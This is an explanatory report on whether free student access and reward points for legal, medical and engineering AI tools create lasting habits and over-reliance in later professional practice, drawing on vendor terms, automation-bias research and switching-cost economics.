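# How free tools and rewards during professional training affect later trust in AI

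## The claim that early use creates lasting trust

Companies that sell research databases, clinical references and engineering software often give them free to students and junior professionals. In American law, the practice goes back to the early days of computer research. West, the publisher of the Westlaw database, began giving law students free access "in the hope of creating career-long customers", according to LawNext's *Which Legal Research Service Do Law Students Prefer?* (2019). AI companies have done the same. Harvey, which sells an AI platform to law firms, has made it free to more than 40 partner law schools since August 2025. Some lawyers, and some of the companies, believe early use creates a preference that lasts into working life. Early use may also lead lawyers, doctors or engineers to trust the tool more than its accuracy warrants, which would be more troubling.

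A law student may receive a password to a legal research service in the first weeks of the course, use it free for three years and then join a firm that has to pay for it. *Westlaw is a Gateway Drug* (2010), written by a lawyer in the Maryland Daily Record, describes part of that transition. As a second-year student with a summer job at a small firm, the writer had to find out how South Carolina law would treat a truck accident. The writer opened three South Carolina cases on Westlaw, not knowing that the firm's subscription covered only Maryland material, and ran up a bill of $1,800. The partner in charge of the account complained that law students "get hooked on Westlaw and Lexis like they're drugs". Later, as a practicing lawyer, the writer admitted to having grown "rather accustomed to Westlaw" and had some doubt about a redesign.

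The story is one person's, told for laughs, but it clearly shows a habit that outlasted law school. It doesn't mention misplaced trust. Westlaw in 2010 returned cases and statutes, which the lawyer then had to read. An AI tool writes the answer itself, so the same habit now carries a new risk that a lawyer will use the answer without opening the cases behind it.

### Four links

The claim is really four claims in a row:

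1. Vendors give trainees free access to a tool, and sometimes rewards for using it.
2. Repeated use forms a habit, so that the trainee reaches for that tool first.
3. The preference survives into practice, when free access has ended and an employer pays.
4. The professional then trusts the tool more than its accuracy warrants.

Students with free access to a tool may never use it, and those who form a habit of using it can lose that habit at graduation if the product changes or disappears. For example, new graduates keep access to most of Lexis, Westlaw's main rival, for six months but lose Protégé, Lexis's AI assistant, according to the University of San Diego's *Summer and Post-Graduation use of Databases*.

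Which research service a lawyer uses also depends on what the employer buys. Kamin-Meyer (2008), in *Westlaw versus Lexis*, reported that a third-year student at Stanford asked her teachers whether learning only Westlaw would put her at a disadvantage in the job market. Her worry makes sense only if firms decide which service their lawyers use. A new associate at a firm that has bought only Lexis may go on preferring Westlaw for years, and may complain about Lexis, but will still use it.

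People in the trade mostly assert that preferences last, without measuring whether they do. Joe Patrice, in Above the Law's *Harvey Begins Law School Program To Get Students Hooked*, wrote that new associates "instinctively log into whichever system they learned in school", but gave no figures. In CCBJ's *Lexis Advance Preferred by Next Generation Lawyers*, Paul Speca, a vice president at LexisNexis, which makes Lexis, described a connection to students "stretching far beyond their days in the classroom". He also told LawNext that most law teachers learned on Westlaw and still tend to lead with it in class. Yet LexisNexis' marketing page *Find out why your colleagues are making the switch to Lexis* quotes an appellate lawyer who trained on Westlaw and found the move to Lexis easy. LexisNexis benefits from describing early ties as lasting where it has won the students and as easily broken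 where it has not, so its statements are weak evidence for either view.

People can have a lasting preference for an AI tool without trusting it too much. Even when they do trust it too much, blaming free access requires a comparison. If lawyers who first used an AI tool at 45 accept its mistakes as often as lawyers who had it free at 23, then the tool itself or the pressure of work is a better explanation than free access during training.

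### Habit, trust and reliance

Habituation here means becoming so used to a tool through repeated use that a person chooses it by default. (In psychology, the word means that a response fades as a stimulus repeats.) Trust is the belief that a tool's output is right or safe to use. Reliance is acting on the output, whether or not one trusts it.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and industrial control. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and concluded that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it. Conversely, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice from systems they had reservations about. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with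 Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about how far they would rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = .425, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which young doctors report high trust in a tool is weak evidence of how they use it.

Calibrated trust matches how often the tool is right on the task at hand. Lee and See had terms for what goes wrong when trust ignores the task. Trust has poor *resolution* when large differences in a machine's ability produce only small differences in trust. It has low *functional specificity* when a person trusts or distrusts the system as a whole rather than its separate functions. A legal research service might be excellent at finding a case by name but much worse at stating what it decided. A student who has learned over three years that the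 search function works may extend that trust to an AI summary on the same screen. Early use could then do harm even though the original trust was well founded.

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong and checking would have shown the error. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it more narrowly, as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust. That would leave out a tired resident who doubts a suggested dose but enters it anyway, even though the patient receives the same dose as if the resident had trusted the tool. The wider definition is therefore more useful for professional work.

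Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own judgment or other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning; in a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both with software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants made 58.8% fewer errors when the software was correct and 86.6% more when it was incorrect. When it failed to warn, they missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, uses "automation bias" for both the tendency and the resulting over-reliance. It requires providers of high-risk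 systems to help human overseers stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

A hallucination is an AI output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. For legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, count a response as a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or falsely claims that a source supports a proposition. In one example, Westlaw's AI tool described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. They also found that marketing material often doesn't define the word. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which a student could easily read as a promise about the whole answer, but it covers only the citations.

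A person can have a strong habit of using a tool and still have well-calibrated trust in it. A lawyer may open Westlaw every morning, refuse to learn anything else, and still read every case before citing it. People can also over-rely on AI without being loyal to any one tool. A junior doctor might use whichever chatbot is free that month and copy every answer into the notes. Magesh and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which a New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 after citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had then been public for less than a year, so a habit formed in law school can't explain the mistake.

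Long use might even improve calibration, since a regular user has more chances to see a tool fail. But Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that understanding how a system works produces calibrated trust and that exposure alone does not. On their reading of earlier studies, people with moderate knowledge of AI judge it best, while very heavy users may rely on it too much. They have not yet tested the teaching method they base on this argument.

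### A worked example

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Anna accepts 95 of the answers, including all 80 correct ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Ben accepts 82 answers, of which 78 are correct and 4 are wrong. Compared with Anna, he researches 2 questions unnecessarily, because he rejected correct answers, but avoids 11 errors.

A user needs to do more than accept answers about as often as the tool is right. Ben's 82 is close to the tool's 80, unlike Anna's 95. But if Carla knows that the tool is right 80% of the time and accepts exactly 80 answers at random, she will accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones on average.

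| User | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of the tool's 20 mistakes accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95 | 15 | 75% | 0 |
| Ben | 82 | 4 | 20% | 2 |
| Carla (on average) | 80 | 16 | 80% | 16 |

Carla's overall estimate of the tool is perfect, yet she lets through more errors than Anna. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory around this difference, separating the loss from following an AI too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Anyone who accepts 95 of these answers must let through at least 15 mistakes, so Anna's only problem is that she accepts too many. Someone who accepts 80 could in principle let none through. Carla needs a way to spot the bad answers, and telling her to be more sceptical would do little to help.

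The phrase "checking would have shown it" also matters in the definition of over-reliance, because accepting a tool's mistakes is over-reliance only if the user could have caught them by checking. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a first-year student cannot tell which ones are wrong. The student's own research is right 60% of the time. If the student accepts every answer, 80 will be correct. If the student rejects 20 at random and researches those questions instead, about 76 will be correct, 64 from the tool and 12 from the research. The student therefore does better by accepting everything, even though that includes all 20 mistakes. A qualified lawyer who did the same would be over-relying on the tool, because the lawyer could have opened the cited case and read it.

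*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that users switch to. It includes only questions on which the user's first answer differed from the AI's, which excludes cases where both made the same mistake independently.

### What would test each link

Law, medicine and software are useful to compare because each has features the others lack. Medicine has data on later behaviour, so researchers can compare the prescriptions doctors write with the drug-company gift rules at the schools where they trained. Law has taken up AI quickly and has explicit rewards. For instance, graduates of the University of the District of Columbia's law school have until June to redeem their LexisNexis Rewards points, according to UDC Law's *Do I have access to research tools over the summer?* Software companies have long offered student licences, so many engineers who trained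 on them are now well into their careers.

Vendors' terms and guides from law and medical libraries readily show whether vendors give access and rewards. It is harder to show that early use forms a habit. Records of which tool students open when several are free would help, and an experiment that gave access at random would help more. A survey of preferences cannot settle the question, because people who like a tool for its quality may leave when a better one arrives. In a 2019 poll of 5,051 American law students commissioned by LexisNexis, 50% preferred its service and 46% preferred Westlaw, but the reason students gave most often was ease of use, LawNext reported.

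To find out whether a preference lasts after training, researchers would have to follow graduates into workplaces that offer more than one tool, or compare people who trained before and after a school changed its rules with people from schools that kept theirs. In either case, they would have to distinguish the tools professionals prefer from the ones their employers bought.

Testing for misplaced trust requires real professionals, questions with known answers, and a tool that is sometimes wrong, as in the test in the table. It would also require comparing professionals who had the tool free in training with those who did not. Existing experiments fall short of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers, and the review found little work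 on how reliance develops over time. In twenty of the studies, participants also answered each question before they saw the AI's advice. That gives a cleaner measure of reliance, but a lawyer who has used the tool habitually for three years may well open it first and never form a separate answer. No known study follows trainees from free access to an AI tool into practice and measures what they accept from it there.

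## What vendors give law, medical and engineering students

The first of the four links is easy to document in law, because law libraries publish the terms of student accounts each spring for students about to start a summer job or graduate. American law students commonly have accounts with the research services Lexis, Westlaw (owned by Thomson Reuters) and Bloomberg Law. At Georgetown Law, new students get their registration details at orientation, before the autumn semester begins.

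The accounts are free for students to use, though somebody often pays for them. Schena, a second-year student at Suffolk University Law School, writes in *Lexis Points* that tuition covers the Lexis subscription. In *Generative AI legal tools for Canadian law schools*, Thomson Reuters offers Westlaw "at no personal cost to students", so the school may still be charged. Newer AI companies such as Harvey give free access to schools as well as students. In each case students see no price, so they don't learn what a search will cost an employer.

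### Study, summer jobs and the months after graduation

During the school year, LexisNexis limits student accounts to "academic purposes", which include coursework, moot court, law review and research for a professor, even when the professor pays. Research for a law firm or company that pays the student counts as commercial, and a student who does it risks losing the account. From May to August, however, students may use the same account at any law firm, court or government agency, because LexisNexis regards a summer job as part of a legal education.

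Libraries don't always describe these rules the same way. Georgetown Law tells students that they can use Lexis for employment-related research during the school year as well as the summer. LexisNexis' own terms don't allow this during the school year, so a student with a paid job at a firm in October would be safer following the company's terms. Harvard Law School repeats the ban on commercial use outside the summer and warns that many firms prefer summer associates (students working at a firm between academic years) to use a firm-issued account for client work.

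Westlaw is stricter, and students may use it in the summer only for non-commercial research, such as coursework, law review, legal clinics, non-profit work and school-sponsored externships. They may not use it when they are billing a client. Georgetown Law tells students with summer jobs at law firms, companies or government agencies to use their employer's account instead. Bloomberg Law lets students use its service for any purpose all summer.

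Graduates keep access to all three services for about six months, under different conditions. The table gives the terms for students who graduated in spring 2026.

| Service | Use in a summer job | Access after graduation | Limits on graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis | Any legal job from May to August, if the employer agrees | Automatic, until 31 December 2026 | Some products removed |
| Westlaw | Non-commercial research only | Six months, for those who register | 60 hours a month; no client billing |
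| Bloomberg Law | Any purpose, if the employer agrees | Automatic, until 30 November 2026 | None |

Westlaw says its graduate scheme, Grad Elite, is meant to build research skills and help graduates prepare for the bar exam. According to Duke Law's *Summer Access to Legal Research Databases*, graduates who use up their 60 hours in a calendar month are locked out until the next month begins. That limit works out to about two hours a day, which is plenty for someone studying for the bar. Graduates also can't use the access for work billed to clients, which rules out most paid work at a firm.

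The libraries disagree about whether graduates keep Lexis's AI features. Harvard Law School lists Lexis+ AI among the products that graduates lose, along with public records, the legal news service Law360 and the Practical Guidance how-to guides. Heller, a librarian at Pace University, gave the same list for 2025 graduates, with Protégé in place of Lexis+ AI. (LexisNexis renamed the whole product in February 2026, according to its *Lexis+ with Protégé*, and libraries use both names.) But Duke Law tells its 2026 graduates that they keep Protégé. Georgetown Law says the standard graduate account leaves out the AI, but graduates can get it back free for as long as the account lasts by enrolling in a "Lexis+ AI Insider Program". This probably explains the disagreement. Westlaw's Grad Elite includes CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant. A graduate in 2026 could therefore keep both companies'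 AI tools until about the end of the year, but only by signing up for each.

Graduates who go into public interest work can get access for longer. LexisNexis gives those at registered non-profit organisations 12 months of access through a scheme called ASPIRE. According to Heller, it covers cases, codes, regulations, law reviews, treatises and Shepard's, a service for checking whether a case is still good law.

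### Points, lunches and graduation gifts

LexisNexis also rewards students for using its product. Students earn points for online activities meant to improve their research skills, and spend the points in a marketplace where Schena found gift cards, appliances, gold watches and a golf cart. At one time they could also buy fractions of cryptocurrencies. In the first year of law school, Schena earned roughly 10,000 points and exchanged them for about $140 in gift cards, or less than $3 a week over a year. That total is consistent with the exchange rate in the same article, 350 points for $5.

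Students can earn points in at least two ways, by doing research and by attending training. LexisNexis' *Navigating Through Your Law Career* (2023), a term-by-term plan for law students, tells them to opt in to "Daily Research Points". In March 2022 the company gave 350 points and lunch to everyone who came to a session on using Lexis in practice, and also raffled prizes, according to the University of Mississippi School of Law's *Lexis Prepare to Practice (350 points & lunch!)*.

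LexisNexis has extended the points to AI training. Its *Let's Get to Work* offered students up to 500 points, worth about $7 at Schena's exchange rate, for completing ten weekly tips on Lexis+ AI that covered prompting, drafting and document analysis. It is unclear from LexisNexis' public material whether students also earn points for asking the AI ordinary research questions. The difference matters for trust because a lesson on prompting can also teach students to check the answer, whereas a point for every question would reward students who copied the answer without reading it.

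Canadian students collect points under a separate scheme, STAR Rewards, where prizes may depend on luck. The Allard School of Law's *Lexis+ Training* advertised 750 points for attending a session, "for a chance to win prizes" during the year. Canadian and American points are therefore not directly comparable.

Some of the hospitality doesn't favor a single company. In September 2026, Lexis and Westlaw jointly gave new students a tour of both services over pizza, as announced in Harvard Law School's *Lexis & Westlaw Introductory Lunch Session for 1Ls and LLMs*.

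American graduates' points expire on 30 June, and the next day their accounts change to a graduate version that comes with a gift. LexisNexis' *Extended Access to Lexis+* offered 2024 graduates either an e-book or six months of one product (Law360, Practical Guidance, a Microsoft Office add-in or Intelligize, another of its subscription services). The standard graduate account removes Law360 and Practical Guidance, among other products, so graduates who choose either one regain access for six months to something they have just lost. LexisNexis gives its reason in the flyer: "We don't want you to head into your legal career without LexisNexis".

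### From databases to AI

LexisNexis was early in giving law students a legal AI tool on a large scale. In autumn 2023 it let faculty and selected students at some schools try Lexis+ AI, which answers questions in ordinary language and summarises and drafts documents. At the end of that year it announced that it would open the product to American law schools generally. Above the Law's *Lexis Opens Up AI Research Tool To 100,000 Law Students* put the number of students at nearly 100,000, which it presented as all the law students in the country. A later LexisNexis press release about Protégé described Lexis+ AI as available in every American law school.

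Thomson Reuters followed a year later, on 1 January 2025, when it gave all its law school subscribers access to CoCounsel, including tools for summarising documents, comparing them and preparing questions for witnesses, according to the company's *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel arrives in US law schools* (2025). Some academic law librarians complained that they had too little time to plan for the rollout, according to CRIV Blog's *AALL CRIV Thomson Reuters Semiannual Call* (2024), notes of a meeting between the company and an association of law librarians.

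Thomson Reuters told faculty in *Introducing CoCounsel Legal* that they would get the next version on 15 October and students would get it on 28 January 2026. It would switch on automatically, and nobody could keep the previous version of Westlaw. The new version includes Deep Research, which plans and runs a series of searches, then writes a report with links to its sources. By April, Thomson Reuters (2026) counted more than 120,000 American law students with access. Like the Lexis figure, this covers all students who could open the tool, whether or not they did.

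Both companies turn on the AI inside accounts that students already use to read cases, so a student can start using it without choosing an AI tool. Researchers studying the effect of free access would have trouble finding American law students who never had it.

Harvey had no such accounts to build on, and signed up schools one at a time, beginning in August 2025. The first six were Stanford, New York University, Michigan, UCLA, Texas and Notre Dame. By the end of September Harvey had added 11 more, listed in its *UChicago, Penn, Vanderbilt, WashU, Boston University, Fordham, BYU, UGA, Villanova, Baylor, SMU* (2025). By mid-November it had more than 25 American schools and was adding four in Britain (Harvey, 2025). The total had passed 40 by May 2026. In October 2026 it was over 100 worldwide, according to Karpmyr's *Harvey* (2026), an article for the Swedish legal news site Dagens Juridik.

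Those totals count institutions, and an institution can join before giving its students access. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law to pilot leading legal AI tool Harvey.AI for research* announced free access for academic staff to use in their research and consider for teaching. Harvey's *Preparing Law Students for AI-Powered Legal Practice* (May 2026) mentioned in a footnote that some schools in the programme had not fully rolled out access. Harvey also lists a business school and Oxford's school of government among its partners. One hundred schools could represent many tens of thousands of students or far fewer.

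Legora, a Stockholm rival of Harvey, started its Legal AI Scholars Program in spring 2026 with nine American law schools. Legora gives the schools the platform it sells to law firms, trains their students and faculty, and helps write course material. Six of the nine were already working with Harvey: Stanford, Chicago, UCLA, Texas, Vanderbilt and Boston University. In September it announced partnerships with three institutions in Britain, Karpmyr reports.

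Smaller vendors have made similar offers. Spellbook, which makes software for drafting contracts, promised participating law schools free access until the end of 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Preparing Law Students for AI in Transactional Practice*. Luminance, another contract specialist, gives students free access as part of a course with assessments, according to LegalTechTalk's *Luminance Brings AI Training to Legal Schools*.

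Some students now have several competing AI tools. King's College London's *King's launches world-first AI Literacy Programme for law students and staff* (2025) announced free access for every law student to Luminance, Legora, Harvey and Lucio from January 2026. The school added a 12-week online course and weekly workshops with practitioners. A school like this is more useful for testing the claim about lasting preference than one with a single vendor. If its graduates mostly settled on one tool, free access alone couldn't explain the choice, because all four were free.

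The University of Chicago's law school is in both Harvey's programme and Legora's, and its dean, Adam Chilton, welcomed the two companies in almost the same words. The school has since set limits, which it describes in *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026). It bans laptops, tablets and phones from the core first-year classes for 2026–27, with some exceptions, and holds the exams without internet access. One reason it gives is that first-year students' ability to judge AI output is "at its nadir". The first-year research and writing course does teach AI, since many students will spend their first summer in workplaces that expect it. The school also sees "no guarantee" that today's tools will still be useful when its current students enter practice. If it is right, a preference for one product may have little time to do good or harm.

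### Certificates and student representatives

Certificates give students a different reason to learn a product, but unlike points, they are valuable only if employers care about them. In May 2026, Harvey launched a free course for students at its partner schools, who get a certificate to show recruiters when they finish. Thomson Reuters and Hotshot, a company that makes training videos for lawyers, jointly issue a certificate for each course completed, which students can add to their LinkedIn profiles. Only one of their four course tracks, AI Foundations, is about AI. The others cover civil litigation, business skills and transactional practice.

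LexisNexis has offered LinkedIn certificates too. Its British website quotes a second-year law student who expects to "definitely keep using it" and thinks the certification will look good on a CV. The company chose the quotation and the student was not yet practising, so it is evidence of little beyond what LexisNexis hopes for. None of these vendors has published figures on whether employers prefer applicants with the certificates.

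LexisNexis has student representatives at 14 Canadian law schools, so trainees hear about its products from someone they know. The representatives train other students, help with research and pass on news of contests, offers and jobs. They also have codes for the rewards scheme, so they can give points and prizes to students who ask for help or come to events. One representative planned sponsored events, a social media campaign, workshops and bucket hats. LexisNexis' *Experience complimentary access to Lexis+ Canada and Lexis+ AI with Protégé* lists the representative among the people a student can ask for the registration link. LexisNexis doesn't disclose on either page whether it pays the representatives.

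Harvey also has student ambassadors and says they helped shape its course. Legora's *Empowering law students to graduate AI-ready* listed a campus ambassador programme as "coming soon". Ambassadors could affect trust in ways that free access alone does not. A student may take a tool's mistakes seriously when a classmate describes them, but a classmate who gives out prizes for the company has some reason not to mention them.

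### Engineering software, general AI and medicine

Engineering students have had similar offers for years. Autodesk, which makes design software for engineers and architects, gives students free access for a year at a time, renewable while they remain eligible. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, does the same and offers graduates a discount. Both restrict the free licences to educational use. MathWorks sells many universities a campus-wide licence for MATLAB, its numerical computing program, and students lose access when they leave. GitHub, the code-hosting service, has given verified students free access to Copilot, its AI coding assistant, since 2022.

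When free access ends, an engineering graduate who likes JetBrains can buy a personal subscription and use it at home. A law graduate usually has no such option. Harvey, for example, sells only to organisations. Roberts and Wilkins point out in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution* that nobody can sign up to try it for $20 a month, as they could with ChatGPT or Claude.

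The companies that make general chatbots have marketed them to students of every subject. In spring 2025, OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada free access to the paid version of ChatGPT for about two months around exams. It also sells universities a campus version, ChatGPT Edu. In August 2025, Google offered students in several countries a free year of its paid AI plan. Anthropic introduced Claude for Education in April 2025, with campus-wide agreements and a student ambassador programme.

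Law students also use these companies' models inside the legal products. Harvey builds on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law, and Legora runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude. A student who switches legal platforms may therefore be trusting much the same model under a different name.

OpenEvidence, the best-known free AI tool in medicine, answers clinical questions with citations to medical literature. It is free to American doctors and other health professionals who verify their status, and medical students can use it too. Advertisers, including drug companies, pay for it, whereas hospitals and medical schools generally pay for subscriptions to established references such as UpToDate.

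A medical student who uses OpenEvidence can keep using it for free after qualifying, without waiting for an employer to buy it. Because free access doesn't end, it is hard to test the third link of the claim, that a preference outlasts free access. Continued use might reflect habit, or just that the tool is free and good enough. Some of the companies whose advertising pays for the tool also make the drugs that doctors ask it about, which raises a question that doesn't arise with Westlaw or Harvey. Drug companies have long given gifts to medical students, and there is better evidence of what followed than there is for free AI tools.

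### What the vendors want

In public, vendors explain these offers mainly as preparation for work. When LexisNexis announced Lexis+ AI for law schools, it argued that law firms expect their summer and new associates to know the most advanced research tools. Thomson Reuters writes of closing the gap between law school and practice, and Legora promises firms a smaller "training burden". Karpmyr reports that Keith Enright, Harvey's strategy chief, went further and suggested that access to AI tools could affect where firms recruit, because firms would notice if one school's graduates arrived ready to work with AI while another's needed months to catch up. This argument also gives every law school a reason to join Harvey's programme before its rivals do.

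LexisNexis also wanted feedback from students and faculty, which it called "critically important" to developing the product. Critics seldom mention this motive. John Haddock, Harvey's chief business officer, said the company's largest law firm customers were eager to see students learn the technology. Those firms have already paid for it, so they benefit if new recruits can use it.

Joe Patrice, writing in Above the Law, sees brand loyalty as the motive for giving students free AI. On his account, legal technology companies spent a couple of years refusing or dodging when reporters asked if they would do so, because AI was expensive to run and the likely return didn't seem worth it. Then costs fell, Harvey decided that free samples were a good investment, and Lexis and Westlaw would now have to compete for students with their premium products. This sequence is partly wrong. Lexis+ AI had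 been opening to law students since the end of 2023, as Patrice himself had reported, and CoCounsel since January 2025, both before Harvey's programme existed. Harvey may have sped up a contest for students that had already begun.

In *Legora launches Legal AI Scholars Program with nine US law schools*, Cameron, an analyst who helped to place Lexis in British law schools in the early 1980s, calls the programme a "customer acquisition strategy". Cameron's reasoning is that students trained on Legora will recommend it within the firms that hire them, and will know it before they encounter Harvey. Legora announced the programme two weeks after raising $550 million at a valuation of $5.55 billion, so it could afford to give the product away. Cameron nonetheless thinks the case for teaching students professional tools was sound in the 1980s and still is.

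The two explanations are compatible, because a company can gain customers by teaching students something useful. Which one fits better depends on the skills students learn. Checking a citation or noticing that an answer has missed a recent case is useful with any tool, while knowing where to find Legora's commands is useful only with Legora. Legora's promise to schools that graduates will arrive with "no learning curve" depends on knowledge of its own product, so it holds only at firms that use Legora.

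Cameron's prediction about advocates holds only if junior lawyers have some say in what a firm buys. Harvey's early history suggests they may have little. Roberts and Wilkins describe how its first customer, the firm now called A&O Shearman, gave the tool to 3,500 lawyers under a single deal with a mandate from the firm's leaders. Hiring people who trained on a tool as students might still make such a deal easier to renew, because more of the firm's lawyers would already be using it.

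Some of the vendors' material is directly about trust, although their commercial motives alone would not make a lawyer trust a wrong answer. When Thomson Reuters announced its partnership with Hotshot, Pat Eveland, one of its general managers, said that professionals are no longer deciding whether to use AI, but "which AI they trust". The company added that its programme would let students make that decision with experience and confidence. In its guide for faculty, it says that users of CoCounsel Legal can "feel confident" that their results are thorough and accurate. Harvey says its student course covers the limits of AI output and the need for professional judgment.

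Cameron worries that students who leave the programme fluent in Legora but unable to question its answers would be more dangerous than those who had never used it. Legora says its students learn when to challenge the AI, but it has not published a test of whether they can.

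## Why early use could last

A free student account pays off for the vendor only if some students keep using the product once somebody has to pay for it. They might do so because switching tools takes time or money, because practice has made them quick with the one they have, because people repeat what they usually do in familiar surroundings, or because a gift makes them feel obliged to the vendor. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same student, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the student starts work.

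### The cost of changing

The economist Paul Klemperer set out much of the theory of switching costs in the 1980s. His *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) distinguished learning costs, transaction costs and "artificial" costs that companies impose, such as the loss of discounts for repeat purchases. A lawyer who moves from Lexis to Westlaw has to learn where things are, which is a learning cost. Moving saved research would be a transaction cost. Giving up LexisNexis points is an artificial cost, though a small one for graduates, who lose their points anyway.

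A person has to learn each product only once. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) point out in their survey of the field, *Coordination and Lock-In*, that someone who already knows two services can switch freely between them. Any single company should therefore find it hard to lock in American law students who learn more than one of the services available to them.

Farrell and Klemperer use a model of two identical companies, one customer and two periods to explain why a company would sell below cost to new customers. Supplying the product costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the customer bears a cost s if they change supplier in between. In the second period, the rival would lose money charging less than c₂, so the current supplier can charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer. Both companies anticipate this profit, so they compete for the customer in the first period until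 the price falls to c₁ − s.

Suppose a product costs $100 to supply in each of two periods, and switching to another company costs the customer $30. The customer pays $70 in the first period and $130 in the second. The total is $200, the same as if switching were free, so in this simplest case the customer loses nothing overall. If supply in the first period cost only $20, the company would pay the customer $10 to take the product. A free Lexis account with gift cards seems similar to this second case.

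Very low introductory prices can attract people who will never buy anything later. Farrell and Klemperer note that this is a particular problem for sellers when the price would have to be negative. For LexisNexis, these people would include students who collect the points and then leave the law.

In the model, the person who gets the bargain later pays the higher price, but in law the student gets the bargain and an employer pays. This probably makes students easier to win than ordinary customers. Klemperer (1987) assumed in another two-period model, in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, that buyers look ahead and are wary of a company with a large market share because it will charge more later. A first-year law student who expects a firm to pay the bill has little reason to be wary. But the firm isn't locked in just because one new associate is. It would be locked in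 only if it cared about the time its lawyers would spend learning another tool.

Farrell and Klemperer add that companies can take advantage of locked-in customers by lowering quality. An AI vendor might move its users to a cheaper and less accurate model without raising the price. A lawyer who trusted the old model the right amount would then trust the new one too much, at least until the mistakes became obvious.

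The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2004) acknowledged little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits, although a few laboratory experiments suggested they do. Two of the studies in the 2007 survey measured switching itself. Greenstein found that American government agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to return to the same supplier, even after allowing for other reasons to prefer it. Shum estimated that households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. A new cereal takes no learning to use, so that figure must include taste or habit. Estimates of switching costs often include everything that makes people stay, so they can't show which cause matters most.

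If lawyers stay with a tool because of switching costs, they should stay only while a rival's advantage is smaller than those costs, and nearly all of them should switch if the rival is sufficiently better. The explanation would look weak if lawyers with access to two services switched within days to one that was only slightly better, or if they refused to switch to one that was far better and took an hour to learn.

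### When a free account pays for itself

How many students a vendor needs to keep depends on what the accounts cost and how much the retained users bring in. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a student account costs the vendor $60 a year for three years, or $180 in total. Each graduate who uses the product in practice because of that account brings in an extra margin of $300 a year for five years, or $1,500. The break-even share is

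cost of the account ÷ extra margin per retained user = 180 ÷ 1,500 = 12%.

If the vendor discounts future money at 10% a year, the break-even share rises to about 17%, because the costs come first. The scheme would still make money if it had a lasting effect on only one student in five. Vendors' willingness to give accounts away is therefore poor evidence that early use changes most students. At most, it shows that vendors expect early use to change enough students to make the scheme profitable. They may also have other reasons to offer free accounts, such as getting feedback or keeping up with a rival.

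Free accounts benefit the vendor only to the extent that students later use the product because of them. Suppose 40 of every 100 students with free accounts go on to use the product at work. If they bring in $60,000 and the accounts cost $18,000, the vendor appears to have made $42,000. But if 30 of them joined firms that would have given them the product anyway, the accounts produced only 10 extra users, worth $15,000, and the vendor lost $3,000. Anyone who counts the lawyers still using the service they trained on will likewise overstate the effect of the training unless they can also estimate how many would have used the service without it.

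The break-even share depends heavily on the cost of running AI. At $300 a year per student, three years cost $900 and the break-even share is 60%. At $100 a year, it is 20%. This fits Joe Patrice's point that running costs at first kept companies from giving students AI.

### Practice with one interface

People get faster at almost any task with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists describe this with the power law of practice:

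T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(1) is the time the task takes on the first attempt, T(n) is the time on attempt n, and b is the rate of learning. With b = 0.19, doubling the number of attempts cuts the time by about 12%.

Suppose a student who has done 100 searches on one research service tries another that is equally good. Assume that a first search takes 10 minutes on either, b is 0.19 for both, and nothing learned on the old service helps with the new one.

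| Search after the choice | Minutes on the practised service | Minutes on the new service | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.2 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| 10th | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 100th | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

Over the next 100 searches, switching services would take the student about two extra hours. To make up for that time within those searches, the new service would have to be about 24% faster at every stage of practice. Even then, the first search on the new service would take 7.6 minutes, compared with 4.2 on the old one, so a student who tried each once and kept the quicker one would stay with the old service.

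The learning rate in this example comes from *Cognitive Lock-In and the Power Law of Practice* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2003), which tested whether the law applied to shopping websites. The researchers used logs of every page viewed on the computers of a panel of American households between July 1997 and February 1999. They measured the length of each visit by people who had visited a travel, book or music site at least three times. The average visit became shorter with practice at 34 of the 36 sites, and the average learning rate was 0.19. Amazon's visitors learned much faster than Barnes & Noble's (0.175 against 0.044).

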